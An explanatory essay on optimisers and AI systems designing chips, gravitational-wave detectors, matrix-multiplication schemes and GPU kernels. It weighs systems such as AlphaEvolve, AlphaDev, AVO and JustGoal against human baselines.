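Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellites, and engineers still design them largely by hand. They usually start from a familiar metal shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides a surface into pixels, so the optimiser can propose almost any shape. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta did this for antennas in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*. The group has used a similar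 approach for power amplifiers, the circuits that strengthen a signal before the antenna transmits it.

Full simulations are slow, so the group trains a neural network to predict how a pattern of pixels will behave, and the optimiser can search quickly using those predictions. The group noted in *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* that accurate predictors can be hard to train without a template to limit the shapes. The network also adds error, because it only approximates the simulator, which only approximates the chip.

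The group published its approach in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, and Sengupta described it in the July 2026 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, a summary of the *Spectrum* article, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. If so, they were compared with a strong human baseline. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* also describes the designs as outperforming traditional chips, but includes no measurements. The work won the top award at a leading microwave conference in 2022 and a journal's best-paper award in 2023. Specialists were evidently impressed, but the awards don't establish how the chips compare with human designs at the same frequency, output power and manufacturing process.

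Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC) use a search much like the hill climber on the drinks can, with no neural network or gradients. It starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, adds or removes a pixel of metal at each step, and scores the result with a full simulation, according to a university article, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026). The pixels can lie in up to seven layers of metal, while the earlier work at Princeton used one.

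Chenna puts the number of possible layouts for a single component at 10³²⁴, which is roughly the number of ways to fill 1,076 pixels if each can be either metal or empty. The program tries thousands of layouts, a tiny fraction of the total. Gruet writes that it continues until it finds "the best possible design", but a search that keeps only improvements can guarantee no more than a local optimum.

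Tower Semiconductor made the chips with its standard manufacturing processes, and the power amplifiers achieved more than 30% efficiency at the high frequencies that car radars use. It is unclear how much better they are than human designs, because Gruet names no human-designed amplifier for comparison, and the efficiency that experts can reach depends strongly on frequency and output power. Chenna says that doubling an amplifier's efficiency would extend a phone's battery life considerably, but he presents this as a possibility, not as a measured gain. A more specific claim is that the design work takes days or two weeks, instead of the six months to a year that expert teams now need.

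Neither group claims to understand its layouts. Sengupta said of the Princeton chips that "humans cannot really understand them", a remark Futurism repeated. Chenna can't explain why his geometries work, and Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, can't say why they go beyond what he could design himself.

Engineers who understand a circuit can predict how it will behave in untested conditions and adapt it when the requirements change, although a customer whose chip passes every test may not need that understanding. The ST5 team needed that kind of understanding when the orbit changed and they had to abandon four-armed antennas. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit from the 1990s is an extreme example of the risk of not having it, because the circuit relied on quirks of the particular chip on which it had evolved.

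### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that reach us from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO detectors detect them by splitting a laser beam at the corner of an L and sending each half along a 4 km arm and back. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, which changes how the two beams combine.

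Engineers have long used computers to tune the mirrors and lasers in gravitational wave detectors. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari let an optimiser change the layout itself in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025). Ten optical elements alone allow more than 100 million arrangements, too many to search one by one, so they built a general template, a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, with lasers at the edges. Making a mirror fully transparent in effect removes it, so the optimiser can choose a layout by adjusting continuous numbers, much as it can with half-filled pixels in a photonic device. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 such numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

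The objective was sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies, and the constraints limited the laser power, the mirrors and the lengths to what the planned LIGO Voyager detector would allow. Krenn and colleagues calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each range, because the search often produced useless solutions when they checked fewer. Their optimiser, Urania, begins with a pool of thousands of designs and runs 1,000 gradient searches in parallel. It chooses better designs more often as starting points and changes them slightly to escape local optima. A separate routine removes parts that make no difference. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

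For their baseline, Krenn and colleagues used gradient methods to re-tune the Voyager design's more than 50 parameters for each target. This makes the study unusually informative, because a new design that beats the re-tuned version must have a better layout, not just better settings. The table gives the greatest improvement in sensitivity for each target.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Compared with original Voyager | Compared with re-tuned Voyager |
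|---|---|---|---|
| General detection | 20–5,000 | 6.8× | 4.2× |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 9.5× | 2.2× |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 5.0× | 4.0× |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 9.0× | 5.3× |

For the earliest black holes, most of the apparent 9.5-fold gain comes from re-tuning the human layout to do a job it was not designed for. For supernovae, re-tuning makes little difference, and most of the gain comes from the new layout.

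These are peak values. On average, the best design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the re-tuned Voyager over the supernova range and 4.1 times as sensitive for neutron-star mergers. A modest gain in sensitivity can still greatly increase the number of events a detector picks up, because a detector with twice the range covers eight times the volume of space. Krenn and colleagues estimate that the design would detect 3.8 times as many supernovae and almost 69 times as many neutron-star signals.

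Nobody has built any of these detectors. Voyager is also only a plan, so both sides of the comparison are simulations. The main comparison includes quantum noise and laser noise, while Krenn and colleagues analysed thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the optics, separately. Their count of winning designs is a little unclear, because they give a total of 50 but the numbers for the four targets add up to 59. A built device can also perform worse than its simulation, as Bi and colleagues found with their smallest splitter, and far more can go wrong in a detector with arms 4 km long.

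Krenn and colleagues went further than the radio-chip designers in working out why their designs succeed. Most of the designs they examined replace the single laser at the corner with a separate laser for each arm. The light from both arms meets at a beam splitter in the corner, which has two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the main beams emerge from the two outputs with opposite signs, while the gravitational-wave signals emerge with the same sign. A mirror across one output sends its light back, so that at the other output the main beams cancel and the signals reinforce.

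In the broadband design, this arrangement uses two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager would need one 152-watt laser. Most of the solutions would not require extreme changes to the existing LIGO sites or new vacuum tubes kilometres long. Physicists now understand the principle, so they could also use it in a detector of their own design.

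## Have optimisers found better algorithms and mathematical constructions?

Mathematical constructions, unlike gravitational-wave detectors, can be evaluated without a simulation. If a program proposes a new way to multiply two matrices, anyone can expand the brackets to see whether it is correct, and count the multiplications to see whether it beats the old way. The evaluator is exact, takes little compute, and scores the finished artefact itself. People in this field still often argue about whether a record matters.

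### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose that one matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product is also a two-by-two grid, with the entries ae + bg and af + bh in the top row and ce + dg and cf + dh in the bottom row. Calculating it this way takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough:

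m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
m₂ = (c + d)e
m₃ = a(f − h)
m₄ = d(g − e)
m₅ = (a + b)h
m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four entries of the product are then

top left = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
top right = m₃ + m₅
bottom left = m₂ + m₄
bottom right = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

The top right entry is the easiest to check, since a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af + bh.

Strassen's scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is no help with eight small numbers. It saves work when the letters stand for large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far more work than adding them. To multiply two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, we can cut each into four blocks, apply the scheme to the blocks, and repeat this for each of the seven block products. Each time the matrix size doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of seven instead of eight. After the ten doublings from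 1 row to 1,024, Strassen's scheme needs 282 million multiplications, while the ordinary method needs about 1.07 billion. For n rows, the number grows as n^2.807 instead of n³, because log₂ 7 is about 2.807.

The scheme works for blocks because it always keeps entries from the first matrix on the left of each product. The order matters because XY and YX are usually different when X and Y are matrices. Applied twice, the scheme multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

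### From a scheme to a search problem

Three lists describe each multiplication in such a scheme. The first gives the weights of a, b, c and d in the left bracket, the second gives the weights of e, f, g and h in the right bracket, and the third gives the weights with which the result enters the four outputs. For m₃ = a(f − h), which is added to the top right and bottom right entries, the lists are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

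We can also write down what the scheme has to achieve as a three-dimensional table T. The cell T(i, j, k) contains 1 if the i-th number in the first matrix times the j-th number in the second belongs in the k-th output, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices the table has 64 cells, eight of which contain 1. If we call the three lists u, v and w, a scheme with R multiplications is correct when

T(i, j, k) = u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u_R(i)v_R(j)w_R(k) for every i, j and k.

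Mathematicians call a table like T a *tensor*, the right-hand side a *decomposition*, and the smallest R that works the tensor's *rank*. Finding a faster way to multiply small matrices means finding numbers that satisfy these equations with a smaller R. Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications gives 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns. An optimiser can start with random numbers and reduce the total error step by step, but it usually ends at a local optimum with a nonzero error.

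### AlphaTensor and flip graphs

In 2022 Google DeepMind built AlphaTensor, a system that turned this search into a game for one player. The board starts as the table T. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player tries to clear the board in as few moves as possible. A neural network learned to play by reinforcement learning. It played many games and became more likely to make choices that had led to good results. Its best-known discovery was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but this works only in an arithmetic that has just the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, and Strassen's 49 remained the record for ordinary numbers.

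AlphaTensor also found a scheme for multiplying 5×5 matrices with 96 multiplications in the same two-number arithmetic. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found one with 95. Their method, which uses no neural network, starts from a correct scheme and repeatedly changes two multiplications in a way that keeps it correct.

Suppose two multiplications, x·y and x·z, have the same left bracket, and we add the first to output P and the second to output Q. We can replace them with x·(y + z), which we add to P, and x·z, which we add to Q and subtract from P. Both outputs stay the same. This change is called a flip, and the *flip graph* is the network of all schemes that flips connect. After many random flips, two multiplications sometimes end up with both brackets the same. The program can then do the multiplication once and use the result for both outputs, which saves one multiplication.

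Every scheme on this walk is correct, so the program only has to count multiplications. By 2025 Moosbauer and Matthew Poole had used a version of the method to reach 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices of ordinary numbers. A simple optimiser in a well-chosen search space had found a scheme with fewer multiplications than a much more elaborate one had. Davis (2025) reports in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end, because DeepMind could not extend it to problems other than matrix multiplication.

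### How AlphaEvolve works

DeepMind's next attempt, FunSearch (2023), was more general. It used a language model to write short functions that build mathematical objects. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three points lie on a line. The previous record was 496 points, and a function from FunSearch produced 512.

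FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, according to the *AlphaEvolve* paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Davis, who is sceptical about much else, calls the drop in samples remarkable and would like to know how DeepMind achieved it.

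To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, which may be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. They also write an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then works in a loop. It draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration from a database of earlier attempts, and puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background material, such as a research paper. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program and stores it in the database with its scores.

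The original AlphaEvolve used two models to write programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash was faster and supplied most of the ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro, the stronger model, occasionally supplied better ones. To save computing time, AlphaEvolve can run easy tests on each program first and run harder tests only on the programs that do well.

AlphaEvolve draws on a varied set of programs, because a search that always built on the highest-scoring one would soon get stuck near a local optimum. To maintain this variety, its database borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of many types, and the other lets several populations develop mostly apart. Novikov and colleagues also found that optimising for several scores often improved the one they cared about. They suggest that programs which do well on different measures tend to work differently, so the model sees a wider range of ideas.

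For matrix multiplication, the starting program was a standard gradient method for solving the tensor equations. AlphaEvolve rewrote this solver, which then found the new schemes, rather than writing the schemes itself. Over 15 rounds of edits, it changed the update rule, the starting values and the measure of error. Its edits included random noise to help the solver escape local optima, and a penalty that pulled the scheme's coefficients towards integers and half-integers. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to such values before checking them, so any scheme that passed was exactly correct.

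The score combined the lowest number of multiplications the solver reached with the share of random starts that reached it. A solver that reaches 49 in a tenth of its runs is probably closer to 48 than one that reaches it in a hundredth. Because the score includes the share, the search can still favour the first solver when the lowest number doesn't change, which may be for a long time.

### What AlphaEvolve found

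AlphaEvolve found algorithms that multiply matrices with fewer multiplications than the previous record for 14 matrix sizes. The table shows some of these sizes and two for which it only equalled the record.

| Matrices | Previous record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 times 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×3 times 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 times 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 times 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
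| 5×5 times 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

The 5×5 record came from the flip graphs. The 3×3 record of 23 multiplications dates from 1976, and later searches have found many schemes that equal it. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large dataset of them.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, always starting from a simple or random construction. It equalled the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It again mostly evolved search programs, each of which tried to improve the best construction that earlier programs had found. Early programs tended to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones tended to make fine adjustments.

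Most of the published improvements are small. In a problem about packing circles, the sum of the radii rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358. In a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets, a bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. DeepMind gave more publicity to the *kissing problem*, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer in three dimensions is 12. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

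Davis doubts that the extra ball matters much. Mathematicians have proved only that the answer is at most 868, so the extra ball closes 0.36% of the gap between the earlier 592 and that limit. The 592 came from a general study of symmetrical arrangements, which he thinks is more likely to lead to further results. He adds that he is not a mathematician and that experts may see it differently. A tiny numerical gain can be important if the construction contains an idea that people can use elsewhere.

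His complaint about missing information is harder to dismiss. DeepMind described the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, but not the 37 or more on which it didn't. Readers could not tell whether DeepMind had also tried the kissing problem in other dimensions, how many settings people had tried, or how much human time and computing each result had taken. The later study by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner partly addressed this by running AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and including cases in which it fell short. AlphaEvolve equalled the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it for several. In some cases it also turned solutions for particular sizes into a formula for every size. The two studies' results agree fairly well, so the original success rate probably wasn't due only to choosing favourable problems.

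Some of the records did not last long. One problem is to find sets of whole numbers that have few distinct sums but many distinct differences. AlphaEvolve used a set of 54,265 numbers to raise the record from 1.1446 to 1.1584. In the same month, Robert Gerbicz reached 1.1730 with an explicit construction of a set with more than 10^43,000 members. No evaluator could list such a set and count its sums, but Gerbicz could use it because he had a formula for the counts.

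### How much is the 48 worth?

The scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices drew the most attention, because nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in 56 years. Davis pointed out that it uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Multiplying two of them takes three real multiplications. If the matrices contain only real numbers, the scheme could need from 50 to 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 are complex.

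This objection was a good one when Davis made it in early June 2025, but it no longer held after Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's scheme later that month into one that still has 48 multiplications but uses only fractions. They needed AlphaEvolve's scheme as a starting point, though AlphaEvolve had not found the version with only fractions itself.

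A second objection is that people already knew how to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications. In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd published a trick for multiplying a row (p, q) by a column (r, s):

pr + qs = (p + s)(q + r) − pq − rs

This uses three multiplications instead of two, but pq depends only on the row and rs only on the column, so we can calculate each once and reuse it for every entry in that row or column. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices this way takes 48 multiplications: two for each of the 16 entries, eight for the rows and eight for the columns. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 with a method that involves dividing by two, and Andreas Rosowski later reached 46 without the division.

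AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications were never a record for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. However, expanding (p + s)(q + r) in Winograd's trick gives the term sq, and the formula works only if sq equals qs. That is true of numbers but not generally true of matrices, so we can't use the trick to multiply larger matrices by splitting them into blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention these older schemes in a footnote and exclude them for this reason. The exclusion is fair, because Strassen's scheme was important for working on blocks, but many news reports didn't mention that AlphaEvolve's record only counts schemes that do.

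Applied repeatedly to blocks, the new scheme needs about n^2.792 multiplications, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this saves about 10% of the multiplications, not counting additions. Davis notes that mathematicians already knew of methods with an exponent of about 2.37, although these are too unwieldy to use. The 48-multiplication scheme therefore improves on a very old record for small schemes, but it didn't change what mathematicians knew about large matrices.

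AlphaEvolve also produced faster kernels and a small change to a chip circuit at Google, where the gains are easier to value in money.

### Lowering the exponent

Mathematicians use the letter ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach as matrices become very large. It can't be lower than 2, since the answer alone has n² entries. Strassen's scheme proves that ω is at most 2.807. Methods with lower exponents usually calculate many separate matrix products together. Suppose that a scheme produces 2^E products of matrices with 2^M rows at a cost of 2^C multiplications. Then

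ω ≤ (C − E) / M

Strassen's scheme produces one 2×2 product, so E = 0 and M = 1, and it uses seven multiplications, so C = log₂ 7. The formula gives 2.807 again.

From 1986 until 2026, every improvement came from the *laser method*. It starts with a tensor that takes little computation but is not a matrix product, combines many copies of it, and then deletes variables until only separate matrix products remain. The choice of what to delete determines E and M. In recent versions that choice consists of thousands of probabilities, and any valid choice proves an upper limit on ω. This suits an optimiser very well, because it doesn't have to find the global optimum and a poor choice only proves a weaker limit.

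*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger et al., August 2026) lowered the upper limit on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The team included Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, who had helped set the previous record. They first rewrote the problem to run on graphics processors, which let them increase the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to nearly seven million. Gradient descent on this larger problem produced about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve produced the other 40% by modifying the gradient descent program, with a five-hour run to score each version. The team then rounded the solution to fractions and checked the limit in exact arithmetic.

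AlphaEvolve's part of the improvement was therefore about 0.000065. People had supplied the theory, the reformulation and the first optimiser. Dupont and colleagues wrote that larger gains would probably require new mathematical ideas.

Their record lasted less than two months. On 6 October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered the limit to 2.37115924. Zadeh achieved this in the same framework by using symmetries to cut the search from seven million parameters to 212,820, and by rescaling the parameters so that those with weak gradients could also improve.

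The same month, OpenAI released papers by an unnamed internal AI model that lowered the limit to 9/4.

| Date | Result | Upper limit on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.371159 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

This last step is almost 30 times as large as all the progress from 1990 to 2025. Li (2026) explains in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* why optimisation had not found it. Work on ω involves both inventing frameworks and finding the best choices within them. Mathematicians had shown in 2015 that even a broad generalisation of the laser method could not bring the bound on ω below 2.3078 with the tensors everyone was using. These search spaces did not contain a good enough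 design, and neither did the space of four-armed antennas for the NASA satellites.

The new idea concerns small matrix products that share variables inconsistently, so that the same index labels a column in one product and a row in another. The laser method gives up some of the possible savings to separate these products. OpenAI's papers contain a way to combine them into one larger product instead. Li calculates that this step alone, applied to the tensor that Strassen used in 1986, lowers its limit from 2.479 to 2.322, which is better than four decades of increasingly refined optimisation had achieved.

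The final version relies on multiplying polynomials, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit construction. Suppose that we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. We do only c multiplications, of A by P₁ − zP₂, then by P₂ − zP₃, and so on. If we multiply the second result by z, the third by z² and so on, and add them all up, the middle terms cancel:

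(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … = AP₁ − z^c AP_{c+1}

If c is large enough, the two remaining terms don't overlap. We can read off AP₁ and use it to recover the other products one after another. There is also a gap between the two terms, which has room for part of one more product. We therefore get c + 2 results from c multiplications, although one result is incomplete and each input is one coefficient longer. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and shows that the exponent can come as close as we like to

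(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

At c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, already lower than the laser method's record. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, and the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

Several mathematicians have published their own proofs of the result. Pass's avoids the abstract theory in OpenAI's version. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. This is stronger confirmation than most results in this field receive. OpenAI has since claimed a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, but the publication The File found no published assessment of it by outside mathematicians when it searched in late November (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*).

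It is less clear that an optimiser, in the sense used for AlphaEvolve, produced the 9/4 result. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and spent an average of three hours' computing on each solution it found. Its goal was fixed and narrow, but it had to produce a proof, and a half-finished proof has no score that a program can raise step by step. The model was also free to abandon the laser method, whereas Dupont and colleagues had built it into their evaluator.

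None of these exponents has made matrix multiplication faster on a real computer. For a matrix with a million rows, the August improvement reduces n^ω by about 0.2%, and the step to 9/4 reduces it by a factor of more than five. Both figures ignore the constant that multiplies n^ω, which Pass describes as enormous for the new algorithm.

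## Have optimisers written faster programs than expert programmers?

Optimisers also work on computer programs, where the evaluator can check the output and time each run. Computer scientists have been trying this since 1987.

### Superoptimisers

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and improves them using rules that people wrote. A *superoptimiser* searches among sequences of instructions for the shortest or fastest one that does the same job. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a search that tried every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on until one worked.

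The best-known result computes the sign of a number x, which is 1 if x is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Most programmers would write this with comparisons and jumps. Massalin's search found a four-instruction program for the Motorola 68020 processor that uses neither. It uses two registers, a and b, and the *carry*, a bit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows or a subtraction borrows. At the start, a holds x and b can hold any value.

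1. a ← a + a
2. b ← b − b − carry
3. a ← 0 − a − carry
4. b ← b + b + carry

| x | Carry after step 1 | b after step 2 | Carry after step 3 | b after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling a negative number pushes its sign bit into the carry, so step 2 leaves −1 in b for negative numbers and 0 for all others. Step 3 sets the carry for every x except zero. Step 4 combines b with the carry.

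Exhaustive search finds the global optimum, but only for very short programs. Suppose there are 50 possible instructions at each step and a computer tests a million programs a second. It would need about six seconds to try every program of four instructions and about 3,000 years to try every program of ten.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up the guarantee in order to reach longer programs. Their system, STOKE, changes a program at random, for example by replacing or swapping instructions. Its cost function adds a penalty for wrong output bits to an estimate of the running time. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises it with probability

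e^(−β × increase in cost)

where β is a setting. If β is 1, STOKE accepts a change that raises the cost by 2 about 14% of the time. It can therefore pass through worse or even incorrect programs on the way to a better one, which a hill climber can't do. For one routine used in cryptography, STOKE's code ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a leading compiler, and slightly faster than assembly code that experts had written by hand.

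### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev attracted far more attention in 2023. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned writing machine instructions into a one-player game, much as AlphaTensor had done for matrix multiplication. They applied this approach to routines that sort three, four or five numbers. These routines matter because functions that sort long lists call them repeatedly on small pieces of the list.

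AlphaDev shortened the routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17 and the one for five from 46 to 42. For four numbers, it only matched the existing 28. The old routine for three numbers at one point took the minimum of A, B and C, although an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev saved an instruction by taking the minimum of only A and B.

The new routines went into a widely used C++ library. DeepMind reported that they made sorting up to 70% faster for very short sequences, but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. Programs this small also didn't need a learned search. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, found routines for the same short sequence lengths by systematic enumeration, without a neural network and in less time.

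### Code inside AI companies

AI companies also use optimisers on their own software. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write a rule for how a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models divides large matrix multiplications into blocks. They gave it half of the matrix sizes that came up in practice and held back the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster by editing code that a compiler had already optimised. These are Google's own measurements, though the held-out sizes make the first result more convincing.

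Anthropic reports a related test in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), in which its Claude models have to speed up code that trains a small language model. It had earlier estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make this code four times as fast. The results are self-reported. Anthropic also measures the speedup against the starting code, so even a large speedup doesn't show that Claude can beat an expert who has spent as long on the problem.

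### AVO and attention kernels

Most of the current evidence comes from GPU kernels, because there are strong human-written kernels to compare against and outsiders can often run the code. AVO, the NVIDIA system that gives an agent full control of the Vary step, worked on attention, which experts have optimised more heavily than almost any other operation.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and looked for bottlenecks with a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. It also had access to the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it could learn from the experts' solution.

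The agent's largest single gain came from a change that resembles Massalin's program. An attention kernel adds up values with weights of the form e^(s − m), where s is a score and m is the largest score so far. When a larger score m′ appears, the kernel has to multiply the running total by e^(m − m′). An earlier version of the agent's kernel checked each time whether this was necessary and skipped it if not. The check made threads wait for one another, so the agent removed it and had the kernel always multiply, using a factor of 1 when the maximum hasn't changed. This also made it safe to use a faster form of memory synchronisation. Together the changes made the kernel 8.1% faster than its previous version on non-causal attention, in which every piece of a text can draw on every other. The gain was 1.6% on causal attention, in which each piece draws only on itself and earlier ones.

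After seven days, the agent's kernel was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 on causal attention and 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. On non-causal attention, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long inputs, but Chen and colleagues found no difference beyond measurement noise on shorter ones.

They also tested the kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, input length and attention type, most of which the agent had not tuned for. It was faster than cuDNN on 68 of them and averaged 10% faster over all 80. It was faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74 and averaged 3% faster. The gains therefore weren't limited to the cases in the evaluator.

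NVIDIA made all these measurements itself. JustGoal later reported independent timings of AVO's released kernels on ten of the input shapes from AVO's benchmark, and found them 1.18 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on average. That is a larger lead than NVIDIA claimed, possibly because the timing methods differed. The independent comparison did not include cuDNN.

### JustGoal

*JustGoal*, by Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, gives its agent much less help. The prompt is a short paragraph followed by four instructions. Besides the points described earlier, it contains only the location of the hardware and instructions to work without saved notes or skills and not to ask questions. The researchers tested this approach on 11 operations and 42 *shapes* (particular input sizes and layouts). Each shape got its own session, usually with Claude Fable 5.1. They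 left one operation out of the comparison because they could not verify its baseline.

The agent's kernels were faster than the best open-source library on 8 of the remaining 10 operations. The table shows seven of the ten, including the two on which the library was faster. Speeds are geometric means relative to the library, and starred figures are calculated from the published times. "Forward" computes a model's output, and "backward" computes gradients during training.

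| Operation | JustGoal | Best specialised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, a cheaper substitute for attention (forward) | 2.34× | 2.2×* |
| Attention with compressed memory (producing text) | 1.9×* | 1.5×* |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network at a time | 1.79× | 1.80× |
| Sparse attention, which looks at only part of the text (forward) | 1.66× | 1.72× |
| Standard attention (backward) | 1.14× | none available |
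| Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet | 0.99× | 1.27× |
| Standard attention (forward) | 0.77× | 1.18× |

The last column shows the fastest kernel for each shape from several specialised systems, including AVO. JustGoal beat these kernels on five of the nine operations that had them. The systems used different models and budgets, so the column compares the finished kernels rather than the methods that produced them.

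Some of the averages depend heavily on one input shape. The 2.34× speedup for Gated DeltaNet is an average over three shapes. On a single short sequence, the agent's kernel took 4.1 microseconds and the library's took 45.5. On the other two shapes, the agent's kernel was 26% faster and 8% slower, which averages only 1.08×. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used another system to produce a kernel for the same operation. It averaged 4.06 times the speed of the library but was slower on 37 of 100 workloads. They attribute the high average to the library's preparation time, which makes up most of its running time when the input is small.

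JustGoal did clearly worse than human experts on the forward attention kernel, where experts have done the most work. Depending on the shape, its kernel was at best 12% faster than FlashAttention-4 and at worst took 2.6 times as long. Its backward kernel was faster than the experts' version, but the average speedup of 1.14× fell short of the 1.2× required in the prompt.

The choice of baseline probably helped JustGoal. The library kernels came from FlashAttention-4 and FlashInfer, an open-source collection for running language models, not from cuDNN, the hardest baseline for KernelSeek in *Ask, Don't Equip*. Each of the agent's kernels also had to be fast for only one shape, while a library has to serve many. This may not matter to a company that runs the same shape billions of times, but it would matter to most library users.

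The agent's own correctness tests missed some errors. When the researchers retested the code from Fable 5.1's single-shape sessions, four of 38 submissions failed. The faults included inaccurate results and missing outputs.

In one session, the agent worked without human intervention to beat a programming contest kernel that took 125 microseconds on long sequences in Gated DeltaNet. Its first version was correct but took 302 microseconds. The agent estimated that it could not get below about 146 in Triton, the programming language it was using, so it switched to lower-level code and reached 154 after almost four hours. It then concluded that this approach was near a memory limit too, and rewrote the main part for a newer type of matrix unit on the chip. The rewrite initially took 235 microseconds, but the agent overtook the contest kernel after 6.2 hours and finished at about 96 microseconds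 after 8.9 hours.

### Does a specialised harness help?

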